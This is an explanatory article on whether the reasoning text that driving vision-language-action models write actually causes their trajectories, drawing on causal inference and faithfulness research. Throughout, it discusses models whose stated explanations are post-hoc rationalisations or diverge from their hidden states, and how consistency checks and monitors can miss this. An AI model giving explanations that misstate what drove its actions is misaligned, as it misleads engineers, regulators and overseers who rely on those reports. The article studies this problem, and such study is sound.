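# Generated Reasoning and Driving Actions in Vision-Language-Action Driving Models: Does the Text Cause the Action?

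## How a driving model produces a trajectory and a text

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs both language and an action. In a self-driving car, the action is a trajectory, the car's planned path over the next few seconds, and the language is usually a short passage about the scene and the intended manoeuvre. The passage reads like a reason for the path, but it is one only if the car would have driven differently had the passage been different. That is harder to determine than it looks, because of how the model produces the text and the trajectory.

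The running example is a truck that has stopped ahead and blocks the left side of the lane. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, writes "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" and outputs a trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) lists this output among the model's failure cases, for a reason explained below. A nudge is a small, temporary sideways shift to gain clearance. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model with the same architecture, distinguishes the in-lane nudge, which stays between the lane lines, from the out-of-lane nudge, which briefly crosses a line and returns.

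### From camera frames to tokens

Older self-driving systems divide the work among separately built modules. For example, one module detects a parked truck and draws a box around it, another predicts that the truck will stay put, and a planner computes a path around the box. If the detector misses the truck, the planner has no box to avoid. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that these errors passing between modules, along with the hand-written rules connecting them, pushed researchers toward end-to-end driving. An end-to-end model is a single network that maps sensor input to a path, usually by learning from recordings of human drivers. It is harder to inspect because it contains no labelled box for an engineer to check.

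Vision-language models were first developed for uses other than driving. They join an image encoder to a large language model. The language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into lists of numbers. The encoder turns an image into lists of the same kind, so the model can process images and words in one sequence. A vision-language model that can also output actions is a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

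In *Alpamayo-R1*, the encoder splits an image of 448 by 280 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a grid of 32 by 20. It then halves the grid in each direction, leaving 16 by 10, or 160 tokens per image. Some of these tokens cover the truck, but none is labeled "truck". The recording cars have seven cameras, which would produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment at this rate, but the paper's experiments use only the two that face forward.

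The model also receives its ego history (the car's own recent positions, speed and heading) and sometimes a navigation instruction. Ego history matters a great deal for what follows because, if the car began drifting right half a second ago, a network can extrapolate much of the nudge from that motion without using the truck or any sentence about it.

### From tokens to text to trajectory

Language models write autoregressively, one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. With $x$ for the images, ego history and instructions, and $c$ for the text,

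$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_t p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, x).$$

After producing "Nudge", the model computes a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 0.9 for "right" and 0.05 for "left", picks one, appends it and repeats the process. In models that write before they act, the trajectory $a$ then comes from $p(a \mid c, x)$, so it can depend on both the sentence $c$ and the inputs $x$ from which the sentence was generated, namely the camera tokens and the ego history. Training may lead the network to rely on either, or on some mixture.

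Hu and colleagues list several trajectory formats: waypoints (positions at set future times), continuous profiles of speed and curvature, direct steering and pedal commands, and plain language. The Alpamayo models use 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, called controls, at ten per second. Simple equations of motion convert these into waypoints. NVIDIA's researchers found that sensor noise degraded training when the network learned raw positions. For example, suppose the car approaches the truck at 10 metres per second and curves right along a circle of radius 100 metres, a curvature of 0.01 per metre. Every tenth of a second, its heading turns by 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. After one second, the car is ten metres further on and half a metre to the right, and an opposite curvature then straightens it out.

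A meta-action is a manoeuvre named from a short fixed list, a level of description between "nudge right" and these numbers. *Alpamayo-R1* has fourteen, including "steer left", "gentle decelerate" and "maintain speed", and a program can work out from a trajectory which of them the car performs at each moment. A nudge right would be labelled "steer right", then "steer left" as the car straightens, then "go straight". The term's meaning varies, even within one company. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super in June, it listed larger units as meta-actions, such as yield, lane change and stop.

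Text and trajectory also differ in what counts as similar. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that a trash bin and a stalled car are very different as words but call for the same swerve. "Nudge left" and "nudge right" differ by only one word, but one of them sends the car into the truck. A network can learn to write well about roads without learning which small differences in wording should make large differences in steering.

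Generating text takes time, and a moving car has little time to plan. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model that produces a trajectory from camera pixels in 160 to 190 milliseconds on in-car hardware. The model generates a reasoning trace, the text that precedes a trajectory, only when needed, so the car drives without generating text on routine stretches.

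### How the models learn

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce recorded examples. Each example pairs a scene with a text and with the trajectory a human driver actually took, and training adjusts the network to make that text and trajectory more probable. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the examples, is

$$-\log p(c, a \mid x) = -\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(a \mid c, x).$$

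The first term covers the sentence about the truck, and the second covers the path around it. The second term does not force the network to use the sentence $c$. If the images and ego history already predict the path, the term can be small even when the network ignores the sentence. *Alpamayo-R1* notes, among the limits of SFT, that joint training does not explicitly enforce alignment between the two outputs and can produce contradictory explanations. The model learns to write its sentence before the trajectory, but human annotators and large vision-language models wrote the sentences it imitates in the Alpamayo data after the drive. They took the causes from the two seconds before the decision and identified the decision from the six seconds after it.

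Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on its own outputs instead of recorded ones. The model generates several outputs for one scene, and a reward function designed by the developers assigns each a number $r_i$. Subtracting the group's average reward gives each output's advantage, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, and training shifts probability toward the outputs with high advantages. Suppose the model makes four attempts to pass the truck, two that pass cleanly (reward 1) and two that clip it (reward 0). The advantages are +0.5 for the clean passes and −0.5 for the collisions. The version in *Alpamayo-R1* weights each output by $\exp(\beta A_i)$ divided by the sum of that quantity over the group, which with $\beta = 1$ gives each clean pass a weight of 0.37 and each collision 0.13. A further term penalises drift away from the SFT model to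 preserve what the model has already learned. When an output contains both a text and a trajectory, the reward applies to the pair, so a sentence that accompanied a clean pass becomes more probable whether or not it contributed to the pass.

### The distance between two trajectories

Researchers mostly compare trajectories by average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). For two trajectories with waypoints $w_1, \dots, w_H$ and $w'_1, \dots, w'_H$,

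$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert w_i - w'_i \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert w_H - w'_H \rVert.$$

In a slower approach to the truck, the car travels at 5 metres per second, and its trajectory has one waypoint per second for three seconds. Each waypoint gives the metres ahead and the metres to the right, so the planned nudge right is (5, 0.3), (10, 0.8), (15, 1.0). Three alternatives follow, with their distances from this trajectory.

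| Alternative | Waypoints | Distances (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | (5, 0), (10, 0), (15, 0) | 0.3, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Nudge left | (5, −0.3), (10, −0.8), (15, −1.0) | 0.6, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Nudge right, one fifth slower | (4, 0.3), (8, 0.8), (12, 1.0) | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

By either measure, easing off the accelerator changes the trajectory more than steering toward the truck does. ADE measures the size of a change but not its direction, so on its own it cannot show that a trajectory moved the way a sentence describes.

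ADE has two uses that are easy to confuse. It measures error when it compares a model's trajectory with the path a human driver took. Manalu and colleagues instead use it to compare two outputs of the same model, one before and one after a change to its input, to measure how much the change affected the trajectory. A variant called minADE takes several sampled trajectories, six in the Alpamayo work, and counts only the one closest to the human path. This penalizes a model less when its samples are split between passing the truck and waiting behind it.

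### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded frames, and its output doesn't affect the frames that follow. If it fails to nudge, the next frame still shows the road from where the human driver's car went, safely to the right. Such a test therefore cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery from them, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. It can also count good driving as an error, such as a sound nudge where the human driver waited behind the truck. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one of several structural causes of the disagreement between the two kinds of test. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, a model can get a good displacement score by extrapolating the car's own motion, a weakness that *LaWanle* (2026) treats as well documented.

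In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the model's output and renders the next frames from the new position. If the model fails to steer around the truck, the next frames show the truck's rear doors ahead. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on 75 demanding twenty-second scenarios in AlpaSim, which reconstructs scenes from real drives. The other vehicles and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements, so they did not brake or swerve in response to the car.

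*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that open-loop displacement errors do not reliably predict closed-loop scores. The study found that scores from NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates each plan for collisions, progress and comfort, were a much better predictor. They had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores, though over only eight methods and with some clear inversions in the ranking. Many of the experiments on reasoning traces are open-loop and report ADE. These limits matter less for testing whether a trajectory responds to a text than for testing whether the car drives well.

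### Why developers want the text

When NVIDIA (2026) announced the first open Alpamayo model in January, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that it allows vehicles to "think through rare scenarios" and "explain their driving decisions". The company also described the reasoning traces as "showing the logic behind each decision". NVIDIA was promising both better driving and true explanations, but a model could provide either without the other.

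Reasoning in language is meant to improve driving in the long tail, the rare situations for which recordings are scarce. A model that can work out in language why a truck is standing where it is might cope with an arrangement of trucks absent from its training data. Evidence for this comes from comparisons of models with and without reasoning traces. Other approaches can also score well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that outscores the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The models also differ in training data and method, so the result does not isolate the contribution of the text.

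Passengers and regulators want to know why a car did something, and engineers want to know what to repair. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that a safety monitor could also cross-check the reasoning while the car is moving. All these uses require the text to be connected to the driving. If a car clips the truck and the log contains a sensible sentence about nudging right, an engineer who trusts the sentence will look for a fault in the steering, when the path may have come from ego history and had little to do with the truck. Hu and colleagues warn that these explanations are generated artefacts and do not faithfully reflect the underlying causal reasoning. Tang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA themselves, see the main danger when a separate planner or output produces the action, because the text can then be a rationalisation after the fact.

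### The question in two parts

To test whether the trajectory depends on what the text says, one could hold the images and ego history fixed, change "nudge right" to "nudge left" in the text, and check whether the path moves left.

Comparing the text with the path is enough to check whether the text describes what the car does, for example whether both indicate a right turn.

A yes to the second question does not imply a yes to the first, because the sight of the truck could produce the sentence and the path independently (the next section makes this precise). In the truck example, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera frames to remove the object named in the text and ran Alpamayo-1.5 again. The new text described nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed roughly the same. The researchers selected this single case for display, so it establishes only that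 this can happen.

How much the text can influence the trajectory depends on how the system connects them, and there are three main designs. Some systems generate commentary that is not used in computing the trajectory. LINGO-1 is an example, which Wayve's *Robot car talk* introduced in 2023 as a "driving commentator". Others, such as AutoVLA, use one network to write the text and then the trajectory in a single sequence of tokens. The rest, including Alpamayo-R1 and DriveVLM, pass the language model's text or internal state to a separate trajectory generator. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists DriveVLM among the models that pair a vision-language model with a separate planner.

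## What it means for a text to cause an action

One small diagram can express the causal question for all three designs, even though their components are connected differently. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) write $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the text and $a$ for the action. Here $o$ is everything the model receives (the images, ego history and instructions, written $x$ in the earlier formulas), $z$ is the sentence about the truck (earlier $c$), and $a$ is the trajectory.

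```
o ───────► z
│          │
│          ▼
└────────► a
```

An arrow runs from one variable to another when the mechanism that produces the second takes the first as an input. The model writes its sentence from the scene, which gives $o \to z$. The trajectory generator usually receives the images and ego history too, which gives $o \to a$. If it also receives the sentence, $z \to a$ is possible but not guaranteed, since training does not force the network to use the sentence.

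*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's written reasoning measurably influences its answer, and whether the question also does so directly. The study replaced the reasoning with random reasoning to test the first influence, and planted a wrong hint in the question to test the second. Each influence can be present or absent, so there are four possible causal structures. The same four apply to the truck example.

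| Structure | What measurably affects the action | With a truck blocking the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | the text | the sentence alone decides the path |
| Common cause | the scene | the images produce the sentence and, separately, the path |
| Full connection | both | the sentence and the images each shift the path |
| Isolation | neither | the car takes the same path regardless |

The same network can fall into different rows on different tasks. When GPT-4's reasoning was replaced with random reasoning, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition and from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. Presumably GPT-4 can add in a single pass but needs the written steps to multiply. Its architecture was the same for both tasks, so a diagram of a driving model's architecture cannot show whether the text affects the action. Fu and colleagues add that every autoregressive model is fully connected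 to some extent, which makes the strength of each arrow more informative than its presence.

### Observing a text and setting a text

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Judea Pearl (2013) contrasts two reports about a barometer. In one, somebody has read it and found the pressure low. In the other, somebody has forced the needle to "low". Ordinary conditional probability treats these reports alike, although only the first is a reason to expect a storm. Pearl therefore writes $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ after observing $x$, and $p(y \mid do(x))$ for its probability after somebody sets $x$ from outside. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), the $do$ operator replaces the function that normally produces a variable with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

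A researcher can test whether the text causes a driving model's action by replacing the sentence the model wrote with another and letting the model compute the trajectory from there. This takes ordinary programming, and the researcher can rerun the model on the same driving situation with only the sentence changed.

The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose trucks block the left side of the lane in half of all scenes and the right side in the other half. The text names the correct side to pass on 95% of the time, while the trajectory depends only on the images and always passes on the correct side. The car then goes right in 95% of the logs that contain "nudge right". But if a researcher inserts "nudge right" into every scene, half the cars go right, the same share as before. In symbols, $p(a = \text{right} \mid z = \text{right}) = 0.95$, while $p(a = \text{right} \mid do(z = \text{right}))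 = 0.5$. The truck's position is a common cause of the text and the trajectory, and accounts for the whole association between them.

### Agreement, content dependence and full mediation

Let agreement, $C(z, a)$, equal 1 when the manoeuvre stated in the text $z$ matches the one in the trajectory $a$, and 0 otherwise. A program or a human judge can compute it from a log of the two outputs, without knowing how the model produced them.

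Content dependence is the claim that changing $z$ while holding $o$ fixed changes $p(a \mid do(z), o)$ in the direction the words describe. The direction matters because a car that brakes whenever its text is missing or garbled depends on having a text, but this doesn't show that it would steer left because the text reads "left". Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, apply a similar distinction to language models. They count an intervention as a success only if the answer switches to the one the altered step implies, since any other change might mean that the intervention had disrupted the computation.

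Full mediation is a claim about the other arrow into $a$. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define faithful reasoning this way for language models, and in the letters used here their condition is

$$p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid z).$$

If the scene affects the action only through the text, changing the scene while holding the text fixed should not change the action. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls any influence that remains a direct effect, and gives hiring discrimination as an example. Gender may affect an applicant's qualifications, and qualifications affect who gets the job, but the court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently had the applicant's gender been different and everything else the same. The driving equivalent is to keep the text "nudge right", remove the truck from the images and see whether the path straightens. If it does,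 the scene affects the trajectory in a way that bypasses the text. Pearl also warns that in nonlinear systems the size of a direct effect depends on the value at which the intermediate variable is held. The camera images might have no effect on the trajectory when the text is "stop" and a large effect when it is "nudge right", so the test needs more than one fixed sentence.

A model can have either property without the other. A model that always drives straight ahead, regardless of the camera images or its own text, satisfies the equation above because its action depends on neither. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second condition. Their method tries to lower the information that the question still carries about the answer once the text is known, and also to raise the mutual information between text and answer for a given question (roughly, how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty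 about the answer). Conversely, a model's text may determine the side on which it passes the truck, while the camera images determine how far it moves over. Its trajectory then has content dependence without full mediation.

That second arrangement is probably the best possible in a car. "Nudge right" does not specify the 0.8 metres of clearance, the bend in the road or the cyclist beyond the truck, and a generator given only those two words would have to guess them. Full mediation is more practical where the answer fits into words. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) enforces it by making the model answer using only its written reasoning, without access to the question. Training raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across tasks, the method came within about three to four percentage points, on average, of a comparable model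 that still had access to the question.

Generated text can strongly influence an action without fully determining it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action, in 396 mismatched pairs. The action from the transplanted reasoning received a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the researchers cut the reasoning off, while the action from the prompt's own decision received 0.13 to 0.17. The effect was weaker where the model already strongly preferred an action. Similarly, a driving model's text may change its action when the scene is ambiguous but have little effect when the road is plainly blocked.

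### Better driving is a separate matter

Even if a model that reasons drives better than one that does not, its text may not cause its actions. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning "functional" if it improves decisions and "faithful" if it reflects how the model arrived at its action.

The distinction between text that precedes an output and text that causes it is older than driving models with reasoning traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) noted that a language model samples its reasoning before its answer, but that this order "does not imply a causal one". They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut its written reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots, and recorded whether the answers changed. The reasoning changed the answer more than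 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

How strongly the reasoning affected the answers had little to do with how much it improved their accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the steps affected the answers more than they did on any other task except algebra.

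*TacitVLA* (Lu, You et al., 2026) compares trained versions of one architecture that differ in whether the action expert, the separate network that produces the trajectory, can read the reasoning generated for the current moment. The version without access to the text matched the version with access on one driving benchmark and three robot-manipulation benchmarks. The researchers attribute the benefit of reasoning to training, where learning to write the text improves the internal representation that the action expert uses. In the driving version, there is no arrow from the text $z$ to the action $a$, because the car does not need to generate the text.

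Lu and colleagues observe that the model generates its text from the same inputs that the action expert already has, so reading the text adds computation but no information. On this view, we should expect the text to affect the action when the model cannot work out the manoeuvre without an intermediate step, as GPT-4 apparently could not multiply without one. Steering around a stopped truck arguably doesn't need such a step, while handling an unusual junction with a police officer waving traffic through might, though none of these experiments tests that.

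### Mechanistic faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues give the most explicit definition for driving. They divide the text into a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a meta-action $z_3$ with a speed part and a steering part. In a faithful model, each step depends only on the step before it, and the action depends only on the last:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\, p(z_2 \mid z_1)\, p(z_3 \mid z_2)\, p(a \mid z_3).$$

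They then state what should happen after an intervention. A model is mechanistically faithful if, for any step $k$ out of $K$ and any replacement $z_k'$,

$$p\bigl(a \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, do(z_k')\bigr) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} p(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid z_k')\, p(a \mid z_K).$$

The left side is the distribution of trajectories after a researcher overwrites step $k$ and leaves the scene and the earlier steps unchanged. The right side is the distribution that results if the model writes the remaining steps from the replacement and then acts on the last step alone. For instance, if the meta-action "lane keeping" is replaced with "turn right", the car must turn right, and there must be no way for the images to restore the original path.

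This is full mediation applied to every step, so it has the same problem with the missing 0.8 metres. Taken literally, $p(a \mid z_3)$ requires a generator to produce waypoints from a phrase such as "lane keeping" without any information about which way the lane bends. The definition makes more sense for the choice of manoeuvre than for the exact path, whose geometry can come directly from the scene.

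Since these interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues look for something they can check on the outputs alone. They choose five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and meta-action, meta-action and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. For each pair $(u, v)$ in this set $\mathcal{C}$, $R(u, v)$ is 1 if the two are consistent in meaning and 0 if not, and the score of a whole output $\tau$ is the product

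$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} R(u, v),$$

so a single inconsistency brings it to zero. Their Proposition 1 holds that if the judgements $R$ are infallible and the model is mechanistically faithful, then $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{F}(\tau)] = 1$. The proof goes pair by pair. Neighbouring steps are consistent because the model generates each from the one before, and steps further apart are consistent because whatever links them has passed through the steps between.

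The proposition needs the generator to turn each phrase into the manoeuvre it ordinarily names, a premise that the interventional equation leaves out. Suppose a generator reads only the meta-action and reliably steers left on "right" and right on "left". The action depends on the text alone, as the equation requires, yet every sentence contradicts the path. The proof sketch excludes this case by assuming that the generation of each step "directly realizes the semantic relation". That is a fair assumption about a model trained on human descriptions, but it is an assumption about meaning, and causal dependence on the text does not guarantee it.

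If the premise holds, an inconsistent output counts against faithfulness, but a consistent output does not establish it, as Foutter and colleagues state. A model may write a flawless description, justification and meta-action yet compute the trajectory from the images without using any of that text, and its outputs would still score 1 every time. Consistency can therefore filter out some unfaithful outputs, but it cannot show that the rest are faithful. The same limit applies to Pinocchio, the critic that Foutter and colleagues train to estimate consistency.

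### When agreement does reveal a cause

Agreement is still evidence of causation under some conditions, and we can work out which. The following argument uses only a standard result from Pearl and some arithmetic, but none of the papers named here makes it.

Pearl shows that once the direct causes of a variable are known, it is superfluous to ask whether the variable took its value naturally or because somebody set it. In the graph above, the only direct cause of the text is $o$. If the model samples a text from $o$ and then samples an action from $o$ and that text, it follows that

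$$p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid do(z), o).$$

Pearl's result requires the random disturbances that affect the variables to be independent. In a language model, the disturbance is the random draw that picks each token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) formally separates this draw from the deterministic computation around it. The disturbances are independent by construction if the trajectory generator draws its own random numbers and $o$ contains every input, including any memory of earlier frames.

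The condition does not hold for the training data. The annotators of the Alpamayo data knew what the driver did next when they wrote their sentences, so the action helped to cause the text. The equation applies to what a trained model generates, regardless of how its training examples were written.

Each fresh sample for the same scene amounts to a small randomised experiment. Suppose the model receives identical frames a hundred times and writes "nudge right" in 95 runs and "nudge left" in five. If the path goes left in those five runs and right in the others, the text caused the difference, because nothing else that varied between the runs was related to the text.

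The expected agreement for one scene is

$$A(o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o) \sum_a p(a \mid z, o)\, C(z, a).$$

The outer sum runs over the texts the model might write, and the inner sum gives the probability that the action matches each one. $A(o)$ equals 1 only if the action matches every text with nonzero probability. If those texts name different manoeuvres, the action must change with the text, which is causation by the previous equation. But if the model only ever writes one text for the scene, or several that all name the same manoeuvre, a single fixed path is enough for perfect agreement, and the formula does not constrain what the car would do under a text the model never writes.

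Less than perfect agreement can be informative too. If the action ignores the text, its agreement for a given scene cannot exceed

$$\max_a \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, C(z, a),$$

the largest share of the model's texts that any single action matches. In the truck scene this ceiling is 95%, reached by always going right. Suppose that many repeated runs show 97%, and that the car always goes either left or right. Even if every "nudge right" run matched, the "nudge left" runs, which are 5% of the total, would have to supply the other two percentage points. The car must therefore have gone left in at least 40% of them. By the same arithmetic it went left in at most about 3% of the "nudge right" runs. The wording has a substantial effect, and nobody had to edit a sentence to find it.

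This only works within a scene and with random sampling. Across many scenes, the texts vary a great deal, but so do the scenes, which makes the scene a common cause of text and action again. If the model always picks its most probable token, each scene has exactly one text, and agreement between text and action is not evidence of causation, however many scenes the researchers collect.

### Two policies behind the same truck

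Suppose two driving policies use the same model to generate text that names the side on which to pass a truck, and the text is correct 95% of the time. Policy 1 chooses a side based on the scene and always passes correctly. Policy 2 passes on whichever side the text names, even when the text is wrong.

| | Policy 1 (acts on the scene) | Policy 2 (obeys the text) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 100% |
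| Correct action | 100% | 95% |
| Response to swapping "right" for "left" | none | the path moves to the other side |

Policy 1 drives better, but its log misleads an engineer one time in twenty, when the text reads "nudge left" and the car sensibly goes right. Policy 2 hits the truck one time in twenty, and its log records the actual reason. A developer who selects for agreement between text and action will therefore prefer Policy 2 despite its crashes. Selecting for driving performance favors Policy 1, even though its text does not affect the car's actions.

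Now suppose the text is always correct. Both policies then agree with their texts and act correctly 100% of the time. They produce the same sentence and the same path for every scene, so no statistic computed from their logs can distinguish them, however large the logs. Pearl calls such a causal question "not identifiable" because two mechanisms produce the same observed probabilities but imply different answers. The policies still differ only in the last row of the table, and filling in that row requires an intervention.

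Better reasoning traces make a common cause harder to detect from outside, which is awkward for developers who want the traces to be good. At 95% accuracy, 59 independent runs have a more than 95% chance of exposing Policy 1 through at least one mismatch. At 99.9% accuracy, the same level of confidence takes about 3,000 runs. Either policy can therefore satisfy a reward for agreement, of the kind used to train some Alpamayo models.

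Removing the truck from the images does not distinguish the two policies either. Both write that the lane is clear and drive straight, Policy 1 because the images show an empty lane and Policy 2 because of the sentence it wrote. Foutter and colleagues, who edit hazards into images, describe counterfactuals of this type as a direct test of causality and faithfulness. They do test whether the scene influences the text and the path, and a car that responds to neither change will fail. But they do not test whether the text influences the path.

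### If the trajectory generator reads hidden states

Many designs pass the trajectory generator hidden states, the lists of numbers that the language model computes at each token and layer, rather than words. The equation $p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid do(z), o)$ still holds, because the hidden states are a fixed function of the inputs and the tokens so far. If a researcher pastes in a new sentence and the model recomputes its hidden states, they are the same as if the model had written that sentence itself. But if the old states stay in memory, the generator never receives the new sentence, so an unchanged trajectory is not evidence about whether the text causes the action.

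Full mediation becomes harder to establish because the hidden states of the reasoning can contain information that the words omit. Wang and colleagues stop a language model's answer from attending to the question, leaving only the reasoning accessible, but they point out that the model formed the reasoning's hidden states while it could still attend to the question. In the truck example, a generator cut off from the cameras could recover the truck's position from the hidden states for the word "truck".

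The generator could even recover a different decision from the one in the text. At the token just before "left" or "right", the hidden state already encodes a 0.95 probability of "right". If the random draw produces "left", that earlier state does not change, and a generator that relies on it will steer right even though the text reads "nudge left". An architecture diagram would show the reasoning as an input to the generator, but the action would not follow the decision stated in it.

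*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied single hidden states from a model's written solution to an arithmetic problem into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. According to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the copied states can recover the correct answer even when the written solution ends in a wrong one. A model's text can therefore give a different answer from the one its hidden states support.

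Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the effect of editing a model's written reasoning with the effect of editing its hidden states. The model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters and had to look up a chain of two to six invented facts, writing down each step. When they replaced a step in the text, the final answer switched to the one implied by the new step in 88.2% of cases. When they kept the text and replaced the hidden states at that step, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that text edits overstate how much of the computation runs through the written steps, and that scores from such edits are best read as upper bounds. The task is artificial and the models are small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to driving models.

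The two edits also serve different purposes. Replacing the sentence shows directly whether the car would have driven differently with a different sentence. Replacing the hidden states shows where in the network the influence travels, which matters most to someone who wants to monitor or repair that route.

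## Commentary from a separate output

If no part of the trajectory computation reads the text, the arrow from $z$ to $a$ in the previous section's diagram is missing, so

$$p(a \mid do(z), o) = p(a \mid o).$$

Overwriting the text does not change the car's path, because the text is not an input to the path. Content dependence is therefore absent by construction, and no experiment is needed to show it. The text may still correctly explain why the car moved, even though it didn't cause the movement. How likely that is depends on what the text generator can access of the driving computation.

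### A controller and an explanation generator

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks. A controller predicts acceleration and change of course from dashcam frames and the car's current motion. An explanation generator then writes a description ("the car stops") and a justification ("because the light is red").

The controller turns the frames into a 12-by-20 grid of regions, each described by a list of 64 numbers, $x_i$. It gives each region an attention weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. A region with zero weight adds nothing to that sum, so the map of weights shows roughly which parts of the image could have influenced the controls. The map is only approximate because the controller computes the weights from the whole grid, so a region can also affect the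 controls by drawing weight away from other regions.

Paid annotators wrote the training text. They watched 77 hours of video from human-driven cars, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are an onlooker's rationalisations, and that nobody can collect a true record of a neural controller's reasons.

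They trained the controller first, froze it, and only then trained the generator, which receives the predicted acceleration and change of course as inputs. The arrow between text and action therefore runs backwards:

```
o ───────► z
│          ▲
│          │
└────────► a
```

This makes some agreement almost automatic. A generator that receives a strongly negative acceleration can write "the car slows down" without using the images. That is probably part of why human judges accepted more than 90% of the descriptions but only about two thirds of the justifications.

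### What attention alignment achieved

Left to itself, the generator forms its own attention map and may take its reason from a part of the image that the controller hardly used. Kim and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. They wanted "introspective" explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, and tried two ways of getting them. Under strong alignment, the generator receives the controller's own weighted sums, so the two networks share one map. Under weak alignment, the generator keeps a separate map $\alpha^j$, and training penalises its distance from the controller's map $\alpha^c$:

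$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,\bigl(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\bigr).$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the maps match. For example, if the controller puts 0.7 of its weight on the stopped truck, 0.2 on the lane line and 0.1 on a shop sign, while the generator puts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on them respectively, the divergence is about 1.17. Training then pushes the generator's weight from the sign toward the truck.

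The researchers scored the justifications with CIDEr-D, which measures overlap with human-written reference text. They also had three judges rate 250 video intervals, and counted a justification as correct if at least two judges accepted it.

| Version | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The judges' figures are too close to support a strong conclusion. Weak alignment beat no alignment by five intervals out of 250, and strong alignment did worse than no alignment. The CIDEr-D gains are larger, but the aligned versions also used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. Without that extra training, the aligned scores were 62.2 and 64.2, so most of the gain appeared only with the sparser attention maps. With those maps, the controller's mean acceleration error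 rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

Individual cases show more clearly how alignment can change the text. In one, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned generators wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one missed that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

However, an attention map shows which regions a network weights, but not how it uses them. Two networks can both weight the truck heavily even if one's output depends on the truck being stationary and the other's describes it as turning. Kim and colleagues note that attended regions may have no causal effect on the controls. They also note that an earlier method, which filters out regions that don't affect the output, removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels, but they left combining it with their generator to future work. Both of their scores are higher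 when the text resembles what a person would say about the video, so a generator could raise either score by matching human expectations more closely while describing the controller less accurately.

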